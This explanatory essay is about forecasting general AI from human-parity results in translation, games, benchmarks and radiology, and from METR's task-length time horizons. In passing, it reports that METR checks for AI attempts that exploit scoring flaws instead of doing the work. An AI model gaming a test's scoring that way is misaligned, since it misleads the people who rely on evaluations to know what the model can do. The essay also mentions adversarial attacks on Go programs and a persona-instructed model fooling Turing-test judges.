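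Microsoft reported 5.1% on Switchboard in August 2017, so the stricter baseline delayed parity on that test by less than a year. On CallHome, the stricter baseline put the machine far behind humans instead of narrowly ahead. Both human figures are valid, but one is the error rate of an ordinary commercial service and the other is that of the best of several careful people. A forecaster has to say which the machine is supposed to match.

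### Questions to ask about a parity claim

Läubli and colleagues made five recommendations for testing translation systems in their 2020 study. Testers should use professional translators as raters, show them whole documents, and have them judge fluency as well as accuracy. Testers should also use only texts first written in the source language, and should not edit the human translation so heavily for fluency that it loses accuracy. The 2019 competition had already adopted the rule on original texts and given raters more context. In that competition, a Czech system that had beaten the human translation the year before lost to the human translation.

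Research on other language tasks points to similar faults. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two popular benchmarks of language understanding on which machines had overtaken the published human scores. The people had often answered only a small sample of the questions the machines answered. Some of the official answers were also wrong, which penalises a person who answers correctly but not a machine that has learned the same mistakes from its training data. *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found many of them neither rigorous nor well documented.

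A reader can check most claims with six questions:

1. Which people set the human level, how many were there, and is the figure their average or their best?
2. How skilled were they at this particular task, and did they have a reason to do it well? A bilingual crowd worker is not a translator, and a badly paid translator may hand in lightly corrected machine output.
3. Did they have the time, tools and background information they would have at work? The same question applies to the people whose working times set the scale for software tasks.
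4. Who chose the texts or tasks, and does the choice make them easier for one side?
5. Who scored the results, did they know which were the machine's, and could they have recognised a subtle error?
6. How large a difference could the test have missed?

If a report doesn't answer these questions, its claim may still be true, but a forecaster should give the first link a lower probability.

### Translation from 2022 to 2026

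By these stricter standards, machines have since caught up with many human references. *REBEAL* (2026) ranks the references among the machine systems in the WMT competitions where annotators marked and classified individual errors. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of six language pairs. The exception was Chinese–English in 2023, the direction of Microsoft's claim, where the reference came 12th of 16, though that may reflect a poor translation more than excellent machines. In 2024, no reference came first. The Japanese–Chinese reference came second, the English–Spanish one eighth, and the two English–German ones sixth and ninth. Microsoft's announcement was premature, but probably by years rather than decades.

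The 2025 competition followed several of the recommendations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the source texts were original and the raters saw them in context. In most language pairs, raters marked each error and then scored every passage from 0 to 100. The human reference was in the top group, meaning no machine was reliably better, in only six of 15 pairs: English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean, and Japanese into Chinese. At least one machine reliably beat the reference from English into Chinese, Czech, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian, and from Czech into German and Ukrainian. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model.

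The organisers had picked news, speech and social media texts that a program predicted would be hard for machines. That makes the machines' wins more impressive, and it may exaggerate the human lead elsewhere. In the two pairs from Czech, the human reference translations lost even though the translators also had an advantage with speech, because someone had first corrected the automatic transcripts against the video.

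The choice of raters may again have affected the results. Kocmi and colleagues list both the raters and the reference's group for 13 pairs. Professional translators or linguists rated six of these, and the human reference was in the top group in five. Either a paid online crowd or a mixed group of linguists, researchers and students from Charles University in Prague rated the other seven, and the reference was in the top group in only one. The languages and translation agencies also differed, so this doesn't prove that the raters caused the pattern. But the 2018 re-tests would lead one to expect it, and it is a reason not to treat the nine losses as settled.

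The results also vary widely by language. The Icelandic reference translation scored 20 points higher than the best machine. Even the top-rated translations into Maasai averaged only 11.5 points out of 100, while the best in every other language pair averaged above 80. Of the kinds of text tested, speech was hardest for the leading systems, probably because most worked from faulty automatic transcripts. Surprisingly, literary texts got the highest scores, but the organisers had not selected them for difficulty, and raters looking for errors may give full marks to prose that is correct but flat.

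People may still have an advantage in style. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares a human reference with the translation system Dubformer and the chatbot model Claude 3.5. The machines were more accurate and the human translation was more fluent, but the three were statistically tied when both qualities were counted. Human translations were also more fluent in the re-tests of Microsoft's system, so whether a machine is "better than a human translator" may depend on the type of text, such as a manual or a novel.

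In 2026 the comparison became harder because WMT included ten language pairs with no human reference. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes substitutes built by having programs pick the best of many machine translations. An early version of the method chose text in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents, including Russian text for 51 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh. On the 2025 data, the three scoring programs agreed with human judges about which of two translations was better only 56% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The programs are useful for spotting broken translations, but they can't establish whether a good machine translates as well as a good human translator.

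That caution applies to a result from the pairs that did have human translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports rankings by another such program. People who corrected machine output had an average rank of 1.3, ahead of every machine, while people who translated from scratch averaged 13.3. In 2018, Microsoft's crowd workers had ranked translations from scratch above corrected machine output. The program may give higher ranks to text that resembles a machine's. But if human judges confirm its ranking, a machine will have to match translators who already use machine translation to reach parity.

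## What followed when machines matched people at earlier tasks

In several fields machines have clearly matched or beaten people, sometimes at tasks that researchers had said required real intelligence. General AI did not follow within a few years of any of these results, for various reasons. Some systems had learned a shortcut that worked on the test and failed elsewhere. Others had a real skill that did not carry over to other tasks or covered only part of a job.

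### Tasks thought to need a general intelligence

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing one of the first chess programs, suggested that anyone who built a strong chess machine would have got to the heart of human thinking. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

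Researchers later called such tasks "AI-complete", the term ModernMT used for translation. Fanya Montalvo coined it by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science. Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for a huge family of others, because every problem in the family can be rewritten as an instance of the NP-complete one. Erik Mueller claimed in his 1987 doctoral thesis that, similarly, a solution to any one AI problem would solve all the rest.

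Calling a task AI-complete is a guess that it has no shortcut, because nobody has shown how to rewrite other AI tasks as that one. To prove that translation is AI-complete, for example, someone would have to turn a different task, such as planning a delivery route, into a text whose correct translation contains the route.

Passing the Turing test comes closest to justifying the label "general AI". The judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation and can ask about anything. A machine that still passed after days of questioning by experts in every field could probably do most mental work that fits into text. Actual tests are far shorter. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants talked with a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then decided which was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73%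 of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's original rules more closely, and only one of its participants mistook the machine for a person. The study used GPT-4, an older model, so the stricter rules may explain only part of the difference. The related GPT-4o, without a persona, had fooled Jones and Bergen's participants only 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a model passed in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, judges who tend to be right twice as often as they are wrong could still have produced this result.

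The AI-complete argument may well hold for open-ended conversation. But a tester always has to cut an open-ended task down to fit an experiment, and the shorter version may have a shortcut that the full task lacks.

### Real skill that stayed inside a game

Deep Blue defeated Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* describes an "alarmist" interpretation of the match, in which the machine might grow into a superhuman general intelligence.

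Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, which gave it a reputation for brute force. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Munakata argue that speed explained only part of its success. IBM had doubled the machine's speed since Kasparov beat it in 1996, but that let it look ahead only a fraction of a move further. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better chess-specific knowledge of openings, the value of positions and patterns of pieces. Simon now placed grandmaster chess near the top of the "moderately difficult" tasks, a level below the hardest, and thought computers were still far behind people in complex everyday settings.

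John McCarthy, another founder of the field, illustrated how narrow the programs' skill was by imagining chess on a board four times as wide (*AI as Sport*, McCarthy, 1997). People would play almost as well, because they divide a board into regions and consider each separately. The programs of the time treated the position as a whole, so they could no longer have searched deeply. McCarthy complained that researchers had used chess the way geneticists would have used fruit flies if they had spent their time breeding them to race. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, Newell (1983) had already distinguished between describing AI by the tasks it performs and describing it by the functions an intelligent system needs, such as recognition and acquiring knowledge. He called these two dimensions "almost orthogonal".

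People who take success at a single task seriously as a sign of general AI complain, with some justification, that sceptics move the goalposts. Douglas Hofstadter once ranked chess with composing music and writing literature, but by 1996, The Spokesman-Review reported, the progress of chess computers had persuaded him that chess was a lesser achievement. If every task loses its status as soon as a machine can do it, no result can ever count as evidence. But someone who learns that a task has a shortcut should downgrade it. The revision is fair when it rests on a check outside the task that the machine could have passed. McCarthy's wide board is such a check, and a program that coped with it would have deserved more credit than Deep Blue.

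After chess, Go was the obvious next test. A typical Go position allows about 200 moves, compared with 35 in chess. George Johnson's New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) estimated that a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose a single move. Johnson wrote that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. An astrophysicist told him that such a victory might take a hundred years.

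It took 19 years for a program to beat one of the world's best Go players. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol 4–1, a result that Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* called the field's highest accomplishment to date. According to PBS's *Google artificial intelligence beats champion at world’s most complicated board game*, DeepMind had trained part of the program on 30 million moves by human experts, until it could predict their next move 57% of the time. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself. Johnson withdrew his claim within weeks, in The New York Times' *To Beat Go Champion, Google’s Program Needed a Human Army* (2016). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that AlphaGo could not generalise even to similar games with different rules.

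AlphaGo could only play Go, but its method was useful for other games. In 2017 DeepMind used a similar one for AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, though it needed separate training for each. Forecasters could therefore have learned a good deal from AlphaGo about what its designers could build next.

Even within Go, a program that plays better than any human can still have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit the superhuman program KataGo. The opponent won over 97% of its games, mostly by luring KataGo into losing a large ring of stones, but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned the trick and used it successfully. KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to its training, but in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*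 (2024) a new version of the attack still won 56% of games, even when KataGo searched deeply. Matches against champions had not exposed the weakness, probably because champions try to play well.

### High scores that depended on the test

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, was the leading test of machine vision in the 2010s. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, were the first to pass its published human level. Their system's five best guesses missed the correct label for 4.94% of the images, compared with 5.1% for one trained annotator who had labelled 1,500 images. That sample was so small that chance could easily move the human figure by a percentage point either way. Some categories, such as the 120 breeds of dog, also suited a machine better than a person. The researchers wrote that their result did not show machine vision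 to be better in general, since machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects.

Four years later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website using the original procedure. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% with one guess and from 96% to 90% with five guesses. The five-guess drop was equal to about five years of progress.

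One might suspect that developers had tuned their models to the old photographs. Recht and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the models kept almost the same ranking on the new ones, and the better models tended to lose slightly less. The new photographs seem to have been a little harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidates, the old scores came back almost exactly. Across all the models, the results fitted a line:

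accuracy on new photographs = 1.11 × accuracy on old photographs − 20.2

By this formula, a model would have needed about 93% on the old photographs to score 83% on the new ones.

The improvement from one model to the next was real, but the year in which models reached a fixed human score depended on small choices about which photographs to include. Recht and colleagues did not measure how well people labelled the new photographs, so we can't tell from their study whether the machines were still ahead.

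Reading comprehension tests had a more serious problem. SQuAD, a Stanford University benchmark, consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a phrase in the paragraph. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba passed the human score of about 82% for giving exactly the right phrase. But Robin Jia and Percy Liang had shown in 2017 that such scores might require little understanding. When they added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it, the average score of 16 published systems fell from 75% to 36%. Those systems were slightly older than the record-breaking ones but had learned from the same data. Many had evidently learned to look for a phrase near words that matched the question.

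GLUE, a set of nine language tasks released in 2018, was meant to reward broader ability. Systems passed its human baseline in little more than a year, and they passed the baseline for its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in less than two years. In one GLUE task, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Tom McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that models with good scores often answered yes just because the two sentences shared the same words. Such a model would take "The judge was helped by the lawyer" to mean that the judge helped the lawyer. The models did far worse than guessing on sentences built to defeat this shortcut. Combining many tasks is therefore not enough to test general ability if each task has its own shortcut.

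### Why a ceiling score gives no date

GLUE and SuperGLUE soon stopped being useful for comparing the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models can no longer be reliably told apart and their scores are close to the highest that seems attainable. Saturation differs from human parity because models can all score above humans and still differ measurably from each other.

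They measure it with an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the expected random error in the difference between them. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the error. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the two models score 92% and 90%. Akhtar and colleagues' method gives an error of about 4 points, so R is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 84% instead, the index would be about 0.05.

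Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, but that count depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the error. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, they calculate it as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so 10,000 questions count as 100. If all 10,000 counted, the error in the example would be about 0.4 points and the 2-point gap would be easy to measure. When the researchers used the actual number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band, out of five. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

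Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from genetics to international law, rose quickly and then slowed as they neared the ceiling. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. A forecaster who extended that rise of about 14 points a year in a straight line would have predicted 100% in 2024, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

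Models kept improving at things MMLU did not test after their MMLU scores flattened, so the plateau did not mean that AI had stalled. The earlier rise in scores could not be used to date general AI either, because it showed only how soon models would exhaust one set of questions. Harder questions would have given a later date. In early 2025 MMLU's lead author helped to release a harder set, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7%.

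Akhtar and colleagues note that if a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined skill, saturation, with scores bunched together near the top, may mean that machines have mastered that skill. In that case, a forecaster can infer that machines have the skill, but not how long other skills will take.

### Skill that did not replace the job

Radiology is the best-known case of a forecaster predicting an occupation's future from a machine's performance on one task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The next year a team at Stanford reported that its program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists.

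Hospitals went on hiring radiologists anyway, and in 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of places. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of images. Most programs that hospitals bought looked for one or a few conditions in one type of scan. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with earlier ones, discuss it with other doctors, carry out some procedures and take legal responsibility for the report. Faster reading may even raise demand for radiologists if it leads doctors to order more scans.

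A program can match radiologists at the most visible part of their work and still leave most of the job to them, so parity at that part is poor evidence that transformative AI is near, even when the skill is real. But a future system that, unlike CheXNet, could also do the remaining tasks could still threaten radiologists' jobs.

### When a general-purpose model reaches parity

Engineers built Deep Blue, AlphaGo and CheXNet for one task each, so these systems could do nothing else. But many recent parity results come from models that also write software, translate and answer legal questions. A defender of single-task signals can therefore fairly argue that the older cases are a poor guide to the new ones.

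The record also could not include a case in which general AI followed parity at once, because general AI has not arrived. If it arrives around 2030, AlphaGo's victory will have come only 14 years earlier, and Johnson's original remark may look better than his retraction. The old cases do show that parity was quite likely even when general AI was far away, because engineers could build a system specialized for the task. When a model reaches parity at a task nobody built it for, that explanation is weaker and the result is stronger evidence that general AI is near.

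In mathematics, more general AI systems have overtaken systems built for the subject. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. They worked from the ordinary wording and within the pupils' time limit. However, Google had given its model extra training in mathematics.

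The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is even harder to attribute to a shortcut. Developers might have seen a benchmark's questions beforehand. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came under suspicion when it emerged that OpenAI had funded it and had access to almost all of it. But nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to leak, so the skill is real, and it includes work that the best mathematicians had failed to do for over 160 years.

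Matching people at one task has not brought today's models equal skill everywhere else, as Epoch AI's office tasks and Mollick's joyless website showed. But these models can do much of the work of writing a report or building a website, though they fall short on quality or judgement, whereas Deep Blue could not have begun either task. The useful question about a general-purpose model is therefore how far its other abilities lag behind its best one, whereas for a specialised system it was whether the system could do anything else at all.

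A general-purpose model's range of skills can also mislead, because the model may owe its success at one task to intensive training in that task, much as AlphaGo owed its success to practice at Go, and may have learned its other skills more or less separately. In mathematics and programming, computers can check the answers, so developers can train a model on enormous numbers of problems without a person marking them. The best test is to give the same model, unchanged, tasks that nobody trained it for. Outsiders can seldom be sure which tasks those are, because developers publish little about their training data.

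The earlier example of Bayes's rule illustrates how much this can matter. In that example, parity had a 60% chance of occurring even if general AI was not near, and it raised the forecaster's estimate only from 20% to 27%. If the system is a general-purpose model with no special training in the task, the forecaster might lower the 60% to 30%, and the same result would then raise the estimate from 20% to about 43%. If the forecaster later learns that the developers trained the model on millions of similar problems, the estimate should fall most of the way back to 27%.

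## Turning the length of tasks into a date

ErnestScribbler notes in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that people have called METR's time horizon "the most important chart in the world". The chart tracks general-purpose models and, unlike the curves for translation and benchmark scores, has no human level at which it ends. Its vertical axis is human working time, which already runs from seconds to weeks and could extend to years. To get a date for general AI from the chart, a forecaster has to choose the length of task that will stand for general AI and estimate when machines will manage tasks that long.

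### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. In the original experiment it also paid them extra for speed or success, according to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. People failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. If nobody has tried the task, or nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates its length.

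METR then gives the AI the same tasks, usually six to eight times each. A program called a scaffold lets the AI run commands and see the results. Most tasks have a clear criterion that a computer can check, so each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Software and human reviewers also look for attempts in which the AI exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and METR re-scores those.

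The AI usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones. To summarise this, METR fits a curve:

log-odds(success) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for the task, in minutes, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α describes how well the AI does on one-minute tasks, and β is the amount the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the log-odds are zero. Solving for t gives:

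50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

Suppose a model has α = 3.6 and β = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. On a 16-minute task its log-odds of success are 3.6 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, which is a 77% chance. On a 256-minute task its log-odds are −1.2, which is a 23% chance. For 80% reliability, the model's horizon falls to 13 minutes. For 99% it falls to 19 seconds, though METR does not report the 99% horizon for real models because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

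For each model, METR chooses the values of α and β that make that model's results most probable. Some of the tasks are similar to one another, so METR gives them less weight. In a family of 16 similar tasks, each counts as a quarter of a task, so the whole family counts as four.

The 50% horizon comes from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, so better results on short tasks can lower it. A METR researcher took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The new results were strictly better, but the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on short tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

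A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though many readers take it to mean that the AI can work alone for that long. When an AI succeeds at such a task, it is typically several times faster than the person. An AI that runs all night may still be unable to do a task that takes a person an hour.

The 50% is an average across tasks of similar length, so a model's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length also has to come from a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do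 one.

### From under an hour to a working week

The first results, from March 2025, covered models from GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of two seconds, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. This brought the total from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The models had not changed, and METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different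 range of difficulty. The measured doubling time therefore depends on the set of tasks as well as on progress in AI, and a forecaster who combines a time horizon from one version with a doubling time from another should say so.

Models soon reached the limit of what the tests could measure. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but had only a handful of tasks that long to test it on.

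On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added far longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) gives the main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

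The original chart showed a doubling every seven months. In the January revision, the rate since 2023 was a doubling roughly every four months. Some press coverage of the update attributed the four-month figure to the original chart, which obscures how much the estimate has shortened.

The update also tested judgement, which a program can't easily score. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through practice and reward, is behind the large gains in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show.

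In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers rated. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The accounts of the first task are hard to reconcile. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. But it also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Perhaps a design can narrowly pass on the rating scale and still be of no use to researchers.

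On any of these accounts, models have improved at designing tests but are still much worse at it than at software tasks whose results can be checked. We can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal ratings a year apart, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Any date computed from the time horizon therefore applies only to tasks with checkable results. A date for general AI would have to include an allowance for judgement, which can't be calculated from the chart.

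### Doing the arithmetic

The calculation itself takes one line:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon)

In March 2025 the horizon was about one hour. A working month is 167 hours, assuming 2,000 working hours a year, so the horizon had to double 7.4 times (log₂ 167) to reach one month. If each doubling takes seven months, that takes 52 months, until mid-2029. If each takes four months, it takes just under 30 months, until about autumn 2027.

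If we start again from November 2026 and count a working week as 40 hours, the same target is only 2.1 doublings away. The table gives the same calculation for other targets.

| Target | Hours | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two working weeks | 80 | 1.0 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| A working month | 167 | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| A working year | 2,000 | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
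| A 40-year career | 80,000 | 11.0 | March 2030 | April 2033 |

In 2025, the forecast date for AI completing tasks that take a working month depended most on the doubling time. Choosing four months instead of seven moved the date by almost two years, while a factor-of-two error in the starting task length moved it by one doubling, or four to seven months. Now that only two doublings remain, choosing 3.6 months instead of 7 moves the date by just seven months. The choice of target now matters most, because requiring a working year instead of a working month for general AI adds 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one.

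The date also depends on the models' present time horizon, which is poorly known. METR found that researchers' estimates of a task's length are within a factor of four of the true length only about 80% of the time. The longest estimates are especially likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. One rough correction lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, which delays every date by half a doubling, or just under two months at the faster rate. METR could not rule out a correction of zero or of 60%.

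ErnestScribbler calculated how this uncertainty about human times affects the trend. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the faster rate. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores when calculating task length, raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

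The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because a mistake that multiplies all the human times by the same amount shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the slope. Those people would finish faster than a typical professional, making the harder tasks look too short. The horizons of recent models would then be too low compared with those of early models, and progress would have been faster than the chart shows.

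Requiring higher reliability also pushes the date back. GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes, according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. The difference is about 2.5 doublings. If it is the same for today's models, the forecast date for tasks that take a working month moves from July 2027 at 50% reliability to about spring 2028 at 80%. METR found very similar growth trends at both levels.

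All these dates are based on the assumption that each doubling is equally difficult. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI got from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

### How the 2025 trend fared in 2026

The March 2025 trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, predicted a horizon of seven to eight hours by November 2026. The measured horizon was about five times as long. On that trend, the horizon would not have reached 40 hours until spring 2028.

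Forecasters could have foreseen some of this. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025. The recent rate was the better guide, but using only the newest data would have led to the opposite mistake, as the doubling times in Time Horizon 1.1 show. METR calculated three, from models since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024. The next table applies each to Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of late 2025, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours.

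| Models used | Doubling time | Predicted for November 2026 | Reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 90 hours | February 2027 |

The measured 40 hours is closest to the middle row's 36. That is a success for the exponential trend, since a forecaster using it would have been nearly right a year ahead. But all three rates came from the same chart, and nothing in the data at the time showed which to use. The match is also partly luck, because METR had changed the tasks again by November, and the previous change had moved GPT-5's result by half.

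In January 2026 Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published a median forecast of 24 hours for task length at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend alone would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought 24 was much too low and guessed over 100, if anyone could still measure it. Starting from 40 hours in November, a doubling every 3.6 months gives only about 52 by the end of December. So the first forecast was probably too low and the second too high, unless the newest models are well ahead of those METR has measured.

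*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth in horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizeable share of the computing budget. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The reasoning is sound in principle, because spending on one part of training can grow faster than the total only while that part is small. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, though the forecast still had a year to run. METR's latest update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

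The best argument for taking the trend seriously is how long it has lasted. There are about 16 doublings between GPT-2's two seconds and a working week, and a forecast that the horizon will reach a working month requires only two more. But it is hard to say what a horizon of a working month would mean.

### What length would count as general AI?

The chart shows the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans, and how fast that length is growing. It doesn't show what length would count as general AI. Forecasters tend to choose a month or a year because these are familiar units, but METR's measurements give no reason to prefer one to the other.

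An argument for a particular task length has to come from the nature of work, and Cotra offers one. Fixing a simple bug might take an hour, and the work can't usefully be divided among several people because each step depends on the last. Very few year-long projects seem to be like this. A project of many months usually breaks down into pieces of a few weeks, much as a school arithmetic test of a hundred questions breaks down into a hundred half-minute tasks. If this were true without exception, AI agents that could consistently do tasks of about 80 hours could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others doing it.

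Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a long project benefit from a general understanding of it that no list of assignments captures. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers don't need this understanding might take two months. "Consistently" also requires more than success half the time. If the gap between 80% and 50% reliability is the same as GPT-5's, an 80-hour horizon at 80% corresponds to one of about 440 hours at 50%, which the present trend reaches around December 2027. METR does not count work that splits easily into separate pieces as one long task, so if long projects do split that way, its chart will have no tasks longer than a few weeks.

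Another argument is that the target is infinite. General AI does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, however long the work takes. If the horizon is the longest task at which a machine keeps up with people, a general AI's horizon would therefore be infinite. An exponential curve eventually passes every finite length but never becomes infinite. So if general AI arrives on a particular date, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point before then.

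That conclusion follows from this definition of a horizon, but METR defines it as the task length at which a machine succeeds 50% of the time. People often fail at long tasks too, so a machine exactly as good as people would also fall below 50% at some length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring machines against human reliability instead of a fixed 50%. The horizon is then the length at which the machine's success rate drops to the human rate, and the post finds that growth on this measure looks faster than exponential.

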